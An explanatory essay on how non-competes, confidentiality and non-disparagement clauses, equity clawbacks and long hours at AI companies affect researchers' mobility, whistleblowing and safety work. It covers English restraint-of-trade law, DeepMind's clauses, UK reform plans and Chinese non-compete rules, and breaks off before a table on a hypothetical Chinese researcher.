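# Non-competes, gag clauses and long hours at AI companies: effects on researchers' mobility, whistleblowing and safety work

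## The contract terms at issue and how they could affect AI safety

Employment contracts at AI companies can bar researchers who leave from joining a rival for some months, revealing confidential work, or criticising the company at all. Employers in other industries use similar terms, and economists have studied their effects on pay and job moves. Some AI companies also expect very long working weeks.

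Staff at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, see test results and internal disputes that outsiders do not. Contract terms that keep these staff from leaving or speaking out may therefore affect AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. People have argued both that such terms improve safety and that they harm it, relying far more on reasoning than on measurement.

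### One researcher's contract

Ines is a hypothetical researcher who joins an AI company in London. Her contract contains every term that matters to the debate, though few real contracts would contain them all.

From her first day, Ines has a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep the employer's confidential information secret. It has no end date and is broad enough to cover the results of internal safety tests as well as training methods. Some of this material also counts as a trade secret, which is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article on AI policy, notes that trade secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience, which she can take to her next job. But after three years of watching some training methods work and others fail, Ines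 could hardly separate her own skill from the company's secrets. With a non-compete, a promise not to work for or start a competitor for a set time after leaving a job, the company does not have to separate them either.

The company pays Ines partly in shares, which she earns gradually over four years. After three years, three-quarters of them are vested equity, meaning shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned by working for the required time. Her team works close to a 996 schedule, which is 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours.

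Ines resigns on 1 March. Her notice period, the time between resigning and leaving the company's employment, is three months. Until it ends, she draws her salary and remains bound by all her duties to the company. The company puts her on garden leave, paying her but keeping her away from work. It also sends her an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the employer, even with true or public information. If she refuses to sign, or signs and later breaks the promise, the company may cancel her vested shares. Taking back pay or equity that someone has already earned is called a clawback.

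Ines's employment ends on 31 May, and her six-month unpaid non-compete begins. The UK government's *Reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) defines non-competes as covering founding a competing business as well as joining one, so Ines cannot avoid the clause by starting her own. She can join a rival on 1 December, nine months after she resigned, having been paid for three of those months. The NDA and the non-disparagement clause continue after that.

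Two legal doctrines limit which contract terms an AI company can enforce against a researcher. The English common law doctrine of restraint of trade makes a limit on a person's work void unless it reasonably protects a legitimate interest. The doctrine of protected disclosure forbids retaliation against someone who reports wrongdoing or danger, if the report meets certain conditions, which vary and leave gaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of the large models. It treats the position of contractors as an open question and does not examine how the protections interact with NDAs, though it calls that issue essential.

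### Why an unenforceable clause can still work

Ines may well obey her non-compete even if an English court would strike it down as too wide. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of a term or penalty keeps people from speaking or acting, whether or not the term is enforceable.

One cause is that employees tend to believe even clearly unenforceable non-competes are enforceable, as Prescott and Starr (2024) found in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*. But good legal advice would not remove the effect, because a small risk of a very large loss is enough to deter people. If Ines's vested shares are worth £2 million and her lawyer puts the chance of losing them for criticising the company in public at 2 per cent, her expected loss is £40,000 before legal fees. She has no financial gain to offset it, since whatever good her criticism does goes mostly to other people. Many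 people in her position would stay quiet even if the chance of losing their shares were far lower.

The company must sue Ines to hold her to the non-compete, but it can carry out the clawback just by cancelling shares that it administers, and then Ines must sue the company. A rival may also be cautious and withdraw a job offer to avoid a dispute, even one it expects to win.

Unenforceable clauses tend to stay in contracts partly because employees obey them. If no employee challenges a clause, courts have no chance to strike it down, and an employer loses little by leaving it in the next contract. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, describes unenforceable non-competes as common.

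### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to put things right, which he called voice. He argued that loyalty delays exit and gives voice more time to work.

Suppose Ines comes to believe that her employer releases models before testing them properly. Her non-compete makes it harder to leave, because she would lose salary and her knowledge of AI would quickly become outdated. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it would halve more than once during her nine months away.

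The NDA, the non-disparagement clause and the clawback make it riskier for researchers to speak out. Long hours may make it harder both to speak out and to change jobs, because they leave less time for job interviews, meetings with a lawyer and documenting a complaint carefully. A researcher who works 72 hours a week and sleeps 56 has 40 hours left, while someone with a 40-hour job and the same amount of sleep has 72.

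Hirschman described two opposite ways in which the option to leave (exit) affects complaints (voice). A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality often go first, and the organisation loses those who would have complained hardest. He gave the example of parents who move their children out of a declining state school. A non-compete could therefore weaken Ines's objections, because her managers know she can't easily leave, or it could lead her to object more, because she will have to live with the result. Evidence from AI companies would be needed to establish which effect is larger there.

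### How the terms could make AI less safe

Critics' most familiar objection to non-competes is that they weaken employees' bargaining power. As the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025) puts it, non-competes make it harder for employees to shop around for better jobs. The safety argument is that a researcher who can credibly threaten to leave can also ask for things other than money, such as another month of testing before a release or computing power for safety experiments. Researchers do seem to weigh such conditions. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), top researchers say they care about access to computing power and influence over what a company builds, and differences of ideology can matter to them as much as pay. But researchers might not use their leverage for safety, and one who is hard to replace might use it to get a model released sooner.

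Another concern is that contract terms could limit what outsiders learn about AI risks. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, warned of serious risks from the technology. Insurance Business' *Experts warn of 'human extinction' if risks of AI ignored* quoted the letter's complaint that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that may be failing to act on them. TechRepublic reported that the signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing bans on disparagement and to support open criticism about risk, with allowances for trade secrets.

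A well-drafted NDA could protect a training method and still leave Ines free to report that her managers cut a test short. A non-disparagement clause is harder to justify as a way to protect secrets, because the NDA already does that. It adds control over opinions and facts, including facts that are already public.

Confidentiality agreements can also hinder checks that a company has agreed to. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) examines outside reviews of whether a company follows its own safety rules, and notes that employees might worry about breaching their confidentiality agreements by talking to the reviewers. The suggested remedies take little effort: managers can explain exactly what the agreements cover, and reviewers can hold private interviews. Where a company does not allow outside review, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial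 Intelligence* (2026) presents whistleblowing as one possible way around the barriers that trade secrecy and copyright create to disclosure.

Long hours could also make safety checks less thorough. Much safety work consists of steps that can be skipped without anyone noticing at the time, such as repeating a test that gave an odd result, reading the logs of what a model did, or asking a colleague to look for flaws in an evaluation. A tired team close to a deadline can skip these steps and still deliver on time. Little is known about how often this happens at AI companies, and most of the evidence for the concern comes from studies of tired workers in other occupations.

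### How the same terms could make AI safer

Employers defend non-competes mainly as a way to protect their investment. The reasoning, as Conversable Economist describes it, is that an employer that expects staff to take information to a rival will limit key information to certain groups and try not to teach it to anyone else. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the British government acknowledged, even while proposing reform, that non-competes can support training and information sharing in some contexts.

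The safety argument for non-competes is that a company with less to fear from departures can let its safety researchers see more, instead of dividing knowledge into compartments. At the highest security level Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, no one with access to a top compartment may have access to another. They call this rule particularly challenging because AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. A safety researcher confined to one compartment might miss a danger that appears only when two pieces of work are combined. The weak point in the argument is the assumption that openness inside the company requires a non-compete. Starr, an economist at the University of Maryland, concludes in *The Economics of Noncompete Clauses* (2026) that in many cases less restrictive terms appear to protect firms' interests. If an NDA gives a company enough protection, adding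 a non-compete restricts the researcher with little further benefit.

Another defence of non-competes is that they could slow the spread of dangerous know-how. Much of what AI researchers know is tacit skill and judgement that they have never written down. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) draws on earlier research that treats job moves as a central channel for such knowledge. Other insights are compact enough to pass on in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore list former employees as a distinct security risk, and add that many might not even recognise what they know as proprietary. If one of those insights made it easier to build a weapon, delaying its spread to another company could matter a good deal.

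How useful a non-compete's delay is depends on how long the protected insight stays valuable. Some techniques give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, so Ines's nine-month non-compete would outlast the first kind but do little to protect the second. To reduce the risk from former employees, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose NDAs, screening at departure and clear warnings about unauthorised sharing, but not a ban on joining rivals. They also include whistleblower protection among their security measures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that security requires silence.

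Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* casts doubt on the idea that limiting researchers' movement protects secrets that matter for safety. Its author does not think that AI companies have much "secret sauce", since models that anyone can download are not far behind the closed ones, and questions whether the secrets they do have bear on safety. Limiting movement would also slow the spread of useful knowledge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made language models both more capable products and better behaved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it to show what a rival could have gained from an early leak, but a longer delay could also have set back safety. They call it "highly contested" whether the wide spread of such insights does more good than harm.

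The last defence is that these terms keep teams together. Research depends on trust and long working relationships, and frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle those who stay, as Axios reports of AI research generally. A safety team that loses two people halfway through a long evaluation may have to start again. Hirschman's point about early leavers supports this defence, because the staff most troubled by a company's conduct may be the ones it most needs to keep. But Ines can still resign under such a contract. If she does, her team loses her work on the first day of garden leave, and no other company gains it until December.

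### When a term is predatory

Critics sometimes call these terms predatory, a word that is useful only if it applies to some of them and not others. Four features could serve as the test, though each is open to dispute: the employer hides the term until late, pays nothing for the restriction, ties it to pay the employee has already earned, or makes it broader than any legitimate interest requires.

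Late disclosure matters because a person who has already given up another job, or who is leaving, can't easily refuse the terms. Workers can learn of a term late even when the employer hasn't deceived them. *Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr), a field experiment with freelance recruiters, found that many seemed unaware of their non-competes until the firms contacted them after the work had ended. Few workers bargain over these clauses. *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2021) found that 10 per cent of American workers with non-competes negotiate over them. Sought-after AI researchers may do better than workers in general, and an employer could argue that a researcher on a very high salary can afford a lawyer and should read what she signs.

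The employer can argue that a generous salary already includes pay for the six idle months. It can defend clawbacks by saying that the share agreement set conditions from the start, so Ines never fully owned what she later lost. That defence is weaker if the condition was obscure or if the company added it when she left. The breadth of the restriction is the feature closest to existing law, since courts in restraint of trade cases already consider whether a limit reasonably protects a legitimate interest. The disagreement there is over what counts as a competitor, and a frontier AI company may include almost any other organisation that trains large models.

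Ines's garden leave passes all four tests if her contract included it when she was hired. The non-disparagement clause does badly because the company gave it to her after she had resigned, offered nothing new in return, and put at risk shares she had already worked for. The non-compete is harder to judge. She knew about it from the beginning, but it left her without pay for six months. Whether that was too long depends on how quickly the company's secrets lose their value, which the company knows far better than she or a court does.

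## Google DeepMind's non-competes and Britain's plan to restrict them

Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, puts non-competes in some of its British staff's contracts, Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing four former employees. They said the restrictions typically lasted six months for researchers and engineers who didn't manage anyone, and up to a year for senior researchers. Some people were paid during this period.

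Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on X that every week someone from DeepMind contacted him in despair to ask how to escape a notice period or a non-compete. He advised people not to sign such contracts. Google responded that its contracts met market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

Google confirmed that the clauses exist but did not specify how common they are. About 1,200 DeepMind employees in London are eligible to vote on forming a union, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), and "selectively" could mean fifty of them or a thousand. A signed clause also doesn't always keep someone out of work, because the company can choose not to enforce it.

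### How an English court would judge the clause

Google's phrase "legitimate interests" comes from the law on restraint of trade. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) explains that this law puts the burden on the employer to show that a non-compete is reasonable. Very little still stops an employer from writing one into a contract.

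To enforce the clause, the employer has to identify an interest that deserves protection, such as confidential information or relationships with clients, though the latter matter less in AI research than in banking. Wanting less competition does not count. A judge may ask why an NDA isn't enough, and the usual answer comes from *Littlewoods v Harris* (1977). The Court of Appeal said there that confidential knowledge can be so hard to separate from the rest, and a leak so hard to prove, that a ban on joining the rival is the only practical protection. Ines's difficulty in separating her own skill from her employer's secrets therefore helps the employer's case.

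The restriction must also last no longer, and forbid no more work, than the interest requires. According to the Department for Business and Trade, courts are likely to accept more than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances. The terms that DeepMind's former staff described run for up to a year, so they just stay within that limit. Judges consider what was reasonable when the parties signed, so a clause that was too broad for a junior post does not usually become valid when the employee is promoted.

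If a clause is too broad, the employer can ask the court to narrow it. The Supreme Court set the present rules in *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019). The case was the court's first examination of such clauses in more than a century, according to Proskauer's *UK Supreme Court examines restrictive covenants first time in 100 years*. Mary-Caroline Tillman had been joint global head of financial services at Egon Zehnder, a recruitment company. Her contract forbade her to "engage or be concerned or interested" in a competing business for six months after leaving.

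The barrister Waseem (2019) explains in *Restrictive Covenants, the Validity Principle and Severance After Tillman v Egon Zehnder* that the dispute centred on the word "interested". Courts had long taken it to include owning shares, so the clause would have stopped Tillman from holding even one share in a rival. The company conceded that such a wide ban would be unreasonable and tried to save the clause by proposing a narrower meaning for the word. Judges will adopt a reading that keeps a contract valid only if it is a realistic alternative, and the Supreme Court decided that this one was not.

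The company then asked the court to delete the words "or interested", a remedy lawyers call severance. Under the blue-pencil test, judges may cross out words but may not add or change any. The remaining promise must still have been given in return for something, which is rarely a problem. The employer must also show that the deletion makes no major change to the overall effect of the restrictions on the departing employee. The Supreme Court found that Egon Zehnder met these conditions, deleted the two words and upheld the rest.

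Waseem points out that this was generous. A single deletion left Tillman, who had been barred from owning even one share in a competitor, free to own all of them, and the court did not regard that as a major change. He concludes that employers can now rescue badly drafted clauses more easily. However, the Supreme Court suggested that an employer who drafts a clause too widely might have to pay legal costs as a result.

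To keep a researcher away from a rival, an employer needs to quickly obtain an injunction, a court order forbidding her to work there. A judge can grant a temporary injunction before a full trial. Under *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), the judge asks whether there is a serious question to try, whether money could later compensate either side, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. The company normally has to promise to compensate the employee if the court later finds that it should not have granted the order. Because a six-month restriction can expire before a trial, judges may arrange an early trial or look more closely at who is likely to win.

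Tillman's case shows how little time the courts have to rule on a non-compete before it expires. She left on 30 January 2017 and planned to join a competitor on 1 May. The High Court granted an injunction on 23 May, when about ten weeks of the restriction remained. The Court of Appeal set the injunction aside, and the Supreme Court restored it in July 2019. By then, as Employment Cases Update's *Tillman v Egon Zehnder Ltd [2019] UKSC 32* (2019) notes, the restriction had expired, so the order was a formality.

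Suppose that Ines, whose employment ended on 31 May, joins a rival in July. Her contract bars her for six months from working for "any business that develops large language models or other software". Her old employer applies for an injunction, and it has an interest to protect because she worked on unreleased training methods. The words "or other software" would also bar her from working for a company that makes accounting programs, which no secret about language models could justify. A judge could delete those words and leave a sentence that still makes sense. If the judge also thought the secrets would stay valuable for six months, Ines would have to stay away from the rival until the end of November.

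Now suppose the clause lasts 12 months and the judge thinks six would have been enough. The judge can't cross out "twelve" and write "six", because that would change the promise. The whole clause fails, and Ines can start work at once. An employer that asks for a longer restriction therefore risks ending up with none. But this can happen only if someone goes to court, where the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs. That gives Ines a strong reason to wait out the 12 months.

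### How far the field moves in six or twelve months

A researcher who spends a year away from work falls further behind when the field is changing quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

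At that rate, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows about threefold over a six-month absence and tenfold over 12 months. METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks. If the trend continued from 27 hours, a researcher who left then would return to models with a time horizon of about 86 hours after six months, or about 270 hours after a year.

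This calculation describes the pace of the models, not how fast a researcher's knowledge ages, so a tenfold longer time horizon does not make her a tenth as useful. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists what the most sought-after researchers bring to a new employer besides technical knowledge: judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to recruit other scientists. Most of that probably lasts longer than familiarity with one generation of models. During the restriction she can also read published papers and use public models, though she misses whatever the laboratories keep private.

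If a training method loses its value within three months, an employer will struggle to make the legal case that it needs 12 months of protection. The employer can reply that in a close race even a few months' lead is a large advantage. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. If six months is long enough to hold back a sensitive paper, a 12-month non-compete for a senior researcher is harder to justify, although the researcher also knows about plans and failed experiments that DeepMind may never publish.

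### Whether the terms keep researchers at DeepMind

Many DeepMind researchers have left for direct rivals despite the company's non-competes. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, examined where DeepMind's researchers and advanced engineers went after leaving in the 12 months to August 2026. Nolan reports that 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. These three companies, which are presumably among the competitors the clauses are meant to cover, took 60 per cent of the leavers.

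Some of the best-known departures came in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the Transformer design behind today's language models and co-led Google's work on Gemini, announced he was going to OpenAI. Within days John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, said he was leaving for Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

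If these researchers had non-competes, the clauses did not persuade them to stay, but the announcements do not show whether anyone had to wait before starting a new job. A researcher can announce a move on the day she resigns and start work months later. The terms may also differ between DeepMind's London and California staff, because California does not enforce non-competes. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. His case shows that a senior researcher can leave and start an AI company in Britain, but not how long he had to wait or whether DeepMind waived any restriction.

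Zeki also reports that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan reports that the ratio of hires to departures in 2025 was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

These ratios are a poor measure of loyalty because they depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. Suppose that two laboratories each employ 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year, but one hires 200 people and the other 1,200. Their ratios of hires to departures are 2 to 1 and 12 to 1, although the same share of staff left both. Some laboratories do grow that fast. Zeki estimates that research and engineering headcount has risen by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic, 97 per cent at OpenAI and 27 per cent at DeepMind.

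A retention rate avoids this problem because it measures how many of a given group of employees remain. The 2025 *State of Talent Report* from the venture capital firm SignalFire found that two-year retention was 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all have their headquarters in California. If non-competes were the main influence on retention, DeepMind's rate should be well above those of the other three, but it was slightly below Anthropic's.

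Zeki's figures allow a rough check of SignalFire's retention figure for DeepMind. Zeki counts 29 named authors on the 2021 AlphaFold2 paper, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. The 55 per cent who remain after about five years imply a steady loss of 11 per cent a year. At that rate, 79 per cent of a group would remain after two years, which is very close to SignalFire's figure. However, people who wrote a celebrated paper are not typical employees, and rivals had more reason than usual to recruit them.

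These figures don't measure the effect of the non-competes, because nobody knows how many people would have left without them. It might have been twice as many. But the non-competes might also have made little difference, since current and former staff who spoke to Nolan attributed the departures to cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration about Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, notes that the losses grew as DeepMind tightened its publication rules. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's human resources team still regards attrition as a major concern, even though some staff have non-competes and researchers' contracts forbid them from ever criticising the company.

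A better test would compare researchers who have non-competes with similar researchers who do not. DeepMind employs people in both London and California, so it could compare departure rates between the two offices for staff of similar seniority and speciality. Differences in pay and in the number of other AI employers nearby would still affect the results. A change in British law would make it possible to compare departures from the London office before and after the change, using the California office to account for anything that affected both.

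Such a study would need data on contracts as well as careers. Zeki compiled information on 20,900 people at ten companies from public sources, but public profiles rarely show what people have signed. The count could also miss recent moves to rivals, because someone on garden leave may still list DeepMind as her employer, and someone waiting out a non-compete may list no new employer. The published figures don't separate safety researchers from other staff, so they can't show whether non-competes hold back people who want to leave over safety.

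### The government's options

British governments have considered restricting non-competes for a decade. When David Cameron's government asked for evidence in 2016, established businesses favoured the existing law, while new ones wanted more flexibility, according to BDBF's *Non-compete restrictions in employment contracts under the spotlight once again*. On 10 May 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced that it would limit non-competes to three months, but it never brought the limit into law.

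The Labour government reopened the question of whether to restrict non-competes in November 2025 with the Department for Business and Trade's working paper. The department estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, typically of around six months. By that measure, the restriction former staff described for DeepMind's individual contributors is ordinary. In an earlier YouGov survey, about half of respondents thought their employer would probably enforce the clause.

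The options would affect a highly paid DeepMind researcher very differently.

| Option | Longest non-compete for a highly paid DeepMind researcher |
|---|---|
| Present law | Six or 12 months, depending on the contract, if reasonable |
| Three-month limit for everyone | Three months, if reasonable |
| Three months at large companies, six at small ones | Three months, if reasonable |
| Ban below a salary threshold | Six or 12 months, as now |
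| Ban below a threshold, three-month limit above it | Three months, if reasonable |
| Complete ban | None |

A ban on non-competes below a salary threshold would most help workers who can't afford a lawyer or months without pay, but it wouldn't help most AI researchers. The department acknowledges that this option could limit the benefits for innovation, because highly skilled people would still be bound by non-competes. One threshold it mentions is £125,140, the income at which the top rate of income tax begins.

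Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), supports banning non-competes below a threshold and limiting their length above it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Taking the Brakes Off UK Growth* also proposes a maximum of three months. The department recognises that a limit might lead employers and workers to assume that any clause within it is valid, when the employer would still have to show that the clause was reasonable. Few people would go to court over three months, so the assumption might never be challenged.

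Several European countries require employers to pay employees during a non-compete, and largely don't restrict its length. The department cites France, Germany and Italy as examples. Germany's Commercial Code sets the minimum payment at half of the employee's most recent contractual pay and limits the non-compete to two years. A researcher earning €200,000 a year would therefore receive at least €50,000 during a six-month restriction.

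A duty to pay discourages employers from putting non-competes in every contract, because each clause they enforce costs them money. It would do less to restrain a company like Google, which can easily afford to pay a researcher half her salary to delay her move to a rival. But it would end the unpaid months that make Ines's clause hard to defend. None of the main options in the British working paper includes such a duty. Austria and Luxembourg ban non-competes for people who earn less than a set amount.

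### The founders' letter and the prime minister's promise

On 29 September 2026, technology founders and executives published an open letter called "Free to Start and Scale". *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the 22 signatories included the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and Synthesia. Inherent Labs, an AI start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published the letter, according to the Ukrainian news report *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026). The signatories asked ministers to ban lengthy post-employment restrictions and to curb long notice periods and garden leave.

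They called labour mobility "a classic collective action problem" because each company hesitates to drop its restrictions while its competitors keep theirs. In a simple example with invented numbers, two AI companies each lose ten researchers a year to the other. Getting a recruit six months sooner is worth £100,000 to the new employer, and losing one six months sooner costs the old employer £60,000. A company that drops its non-competes alone loses £600,000 and gains nothing. If both drop them, each also gains £1 million and ends up £400,000 better off. Neither will move first, so a law that binds both companies can leave them better off.

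The argument is weaker when the companies differ in size and appeal. If a large laboratory loses ten researchers a year to start-ups and hires only two from them, then on the same figures abolishing non-competes costs it £600,000 and brings in £200,000, a net loss of £400,000. The start-ups make a net gain of £880,000. The economy as a whole still gains, but the large laboratory has good reason to oppose the change, so a coordination problem is only part of the explanation. The split between old and new businesses in 2016 is consistent with this.

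Andy Burnham, the prime minister, responded to the letter ten days later, in a speech in Manchester on 9 October. He said that the use of non-competes had "gone too far" and called them a "drag on innovation" (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). He promised legislation to stop the clauses being a barrier to hiring for promising start-ups and growing firms. He also said that workers in the "everyday economy" should be free to move, and that the government would bring forward options on the wider use of restrictive practices.

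Burnham did not say in the speech whether he meant a ban, a limit on length or something else, although Tech.eu ran the headline *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026). In *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, a note from a barristers' chambers published on the day of the speech, Crane (2026) wrote that the government clearly intended to act but that it was not yet clear how.

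The emphasis on start-ups matters for DeepMind because a law could free people to join small or growing companies but leave restrictions in place for moves to large ones. Such a law would help a researcher who wanted to join Inherent Labs, but perhaps not one who wanted to join Meta. Three big American companies took most of DeepMind's recent leavers, so the law might change little about where its researchers go. It could also lead some of them to choose start-ups because they could begin work there sooner.

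### Objections from finance and the switch to garden leave

Financial companies are the plan's most vocal opponents. Their trade bodies say they accept some reform but want to keep the clauses. Miles Celic, chief executive of TheCityUK, which represents large financial firms, argued against a "one size fits all" approach. Jiří Król of the Alternative Investment Management Association, which speaks for hedge funds, said ministers risked "throwing the baby out with the bathwater" in their effort to help technology companies. According to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds and banks oppose UK plan to restrict non-compete clauses*, the industry wants to protect its intellectual property, its client relationships and its spending on developing key employees.

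Finance uses much longer restrictions than the ones DeepMind's former staff described. Portfolio managers at some leading hedge funds have to wait 18 months to two years before joining a rival, and analysts may wait about a year. A general rule written with AI start-ups in mind would therefore affect hedge funds more than DeepMind. The two industries also protect partly different things. A departing banker may take clients with her, which a narrower clause against dealing with those clients could prevent. An AI researcher mostly takes knowledge, and the narrower clause that covers it, an NDA, is hard for her old employer to police.

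Some lawyers doubt that Britain needs a new law. Ward-Brennan (2026) reports in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that David Palmer, a partner at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, said a long line of court decisions already restricts unreasonable clauses. He is right about the decisions, but they protect only people who are willing to risk a lawsuit or whose new employer will take the risk for them. A DeepMind researcher with an offer from Anthropic may have that support, but one who wants to found a company with two friends probably does not.

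A more practical worry is that employers will reach the same result by other means. In August 2026, before Burnham's speech, *City leaders weigh employment policy alternatives to non-competes* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reported that City of London businesses expected non-competes to become less effective and were looking for alternatives. The obvious one is garden leave. An employer that loses its six-month non-compete can ask new recruits to accept a longer notice period, then send them home when they resign. The founders made the same point in their letter and wanted limits on notice periods and garden leave as well.

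Ines has three months of garden leave followed by six unpaid months under her non-compete. If Britain banned non-competes and her contract required nine months' notice instead, she still could not join a rival until 1 December. She would draw her salary throughout, which is an important improvement, but her knowledge of unpublished work would be just as out of date by the time she could start. As an employee, she would also still owe her employer a duty of loyalty, which would stop her from setting up a competing business during those months.

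Because the employer pays for garden leave, it has a reason to reserve long notice periods for people with valuable secrets. At a salary of £200,000, the extra six months would cost Ines's employer £100,000. The department counts pay during garden leave among the possible benefits of a ban. But a company like Google can afford to keep far more people at home than a start-up can, so a ban that left garden leave untouched could help the richest employers hold on to staff. That advantage would take time to have much effect, because an employer generally can't lengthen an existing employee's notice period without her agreement. Courts can also refuse to enforce garden leave that lasts longer than the employer reasonably needs.

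The department expects that some employers would also respond in other ways, perhaps by tightening confidentiality clauses, withdrawing deferred pay from people who join a competitor, or sharing less information inside the company. Withdrawing deferred pay may be the most troubling of these for AI safety, because a researcher who leaves could lose money she has been counting on.

After the speech, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the government would also consider other restrictions besides non-competes, such as long notice periods, according to Сизов. The Budget in late October did little to clarify what the law would contain, as Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* reports. In early December 2026 the common law of restraint of trade still governed DeepMind's non-competes, so a researcher who resigned that month had to take the one in her contract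 into account.

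## China's limits on AI researchers who change jobs or travel

In China, an employer that enforces a non-compete against a former employee must pay her every month until it ends. A researcher there can expect some income while she waits to join a rival, unlike Ines in London. But according to news reports, some leading Chinese AI researchers need government approval to travel abroad, which could keep them from taking a job in another country.

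### What the law requires

China's Labour Contract Law, which took effect in 2008, sets the rules on non-competes. Article 23, as translated in China Daily's *Labor Contract Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), allows an employer to agree a non-compete with a worker who has a duty of confidentiality. The employer pays the worker monthly compensation after the job ends, and a worker who breaks the agreement owes a penalty. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Non-compete compensation standards clarified* (2025) explains that Article 24 allows non-competes only for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The article also limits them to two years, while English courts rarely accept more than one.

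A researcher who trains unreleased models would normally fall within these groups. But an employer can give almost anyone a duty of confidentiality by asking them to sign an NDA. The Supreme People's Court addressed this in a judicial interpretation that took effect on 1 September 2025, according to CMS's *New Updates on Implementing Non-Competition Obligations in China* (2025). A non-compete clause is now invalid if the employee had no access to the employer's secrets, and the employer must prove that she did, according to China Briefing's *Non-Compete Agreements in China*. The clause's length, territory and range of forbidden work must also fit the secrets she knew. Previously, Chinese courts had tended to put employers' interests ahead of workers' freedom to choose a job, according to JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency.

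The statute does not set the amount an employer must pay. If the contract does not set it either, the Supreme People's Court's default is 30 per cent of the employee's average monthly pay over the 12 months before she left, or the local minimum wage if that is higher. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) notes that the minimum varies from place to place. Because the 30 per cent is a default, a contract could set a lower figure where local rules allowed it.

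China's labour ministry tried to raise these standards in compliance guidelines on non-competes issued on 4 September 2025. Monthly compensation should generally be at least 30 per cent of previous average pay, whatever the contract says, and at least 50 per cent if the non-compete lasts more than a year. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, though an employer that ignores them may find it harder to persuade an arbitrator that its terms are fair.

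Under the guidelines, an employer must pay compensation in money every month after the employee leaves. It cannot refuse by claiming that her salary or bonus already covered the compensation, though British employers can still use that defence.

An employee can get out of the non-compete if the employer stops paying compensation for it. The established rule, according to the Shanghai government's explainer, allows release after three months without payment. Under the guidelines, she may stop complying sooner if payment is more than a month late and the employer still doesn't pay after a reminder. It would be wise to send the reminder in writing, because an employee who starts work at a rival too early could owe the penalty.

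### What a non-compete costs a well-paid researcher

Lin is a hypothetical researcher in Hangzhou who earned an average of 100,000 yuan a month in his last year at an AI company. The table shows what he would receive under three versions of a non-compete, and how much worse off he would be than if he had gone straight to a rival at the same salary. It assumes he does no other work. He could reduce his loss by taking a job that doesn't compete with his old employer, such as applying AI in a hospital.

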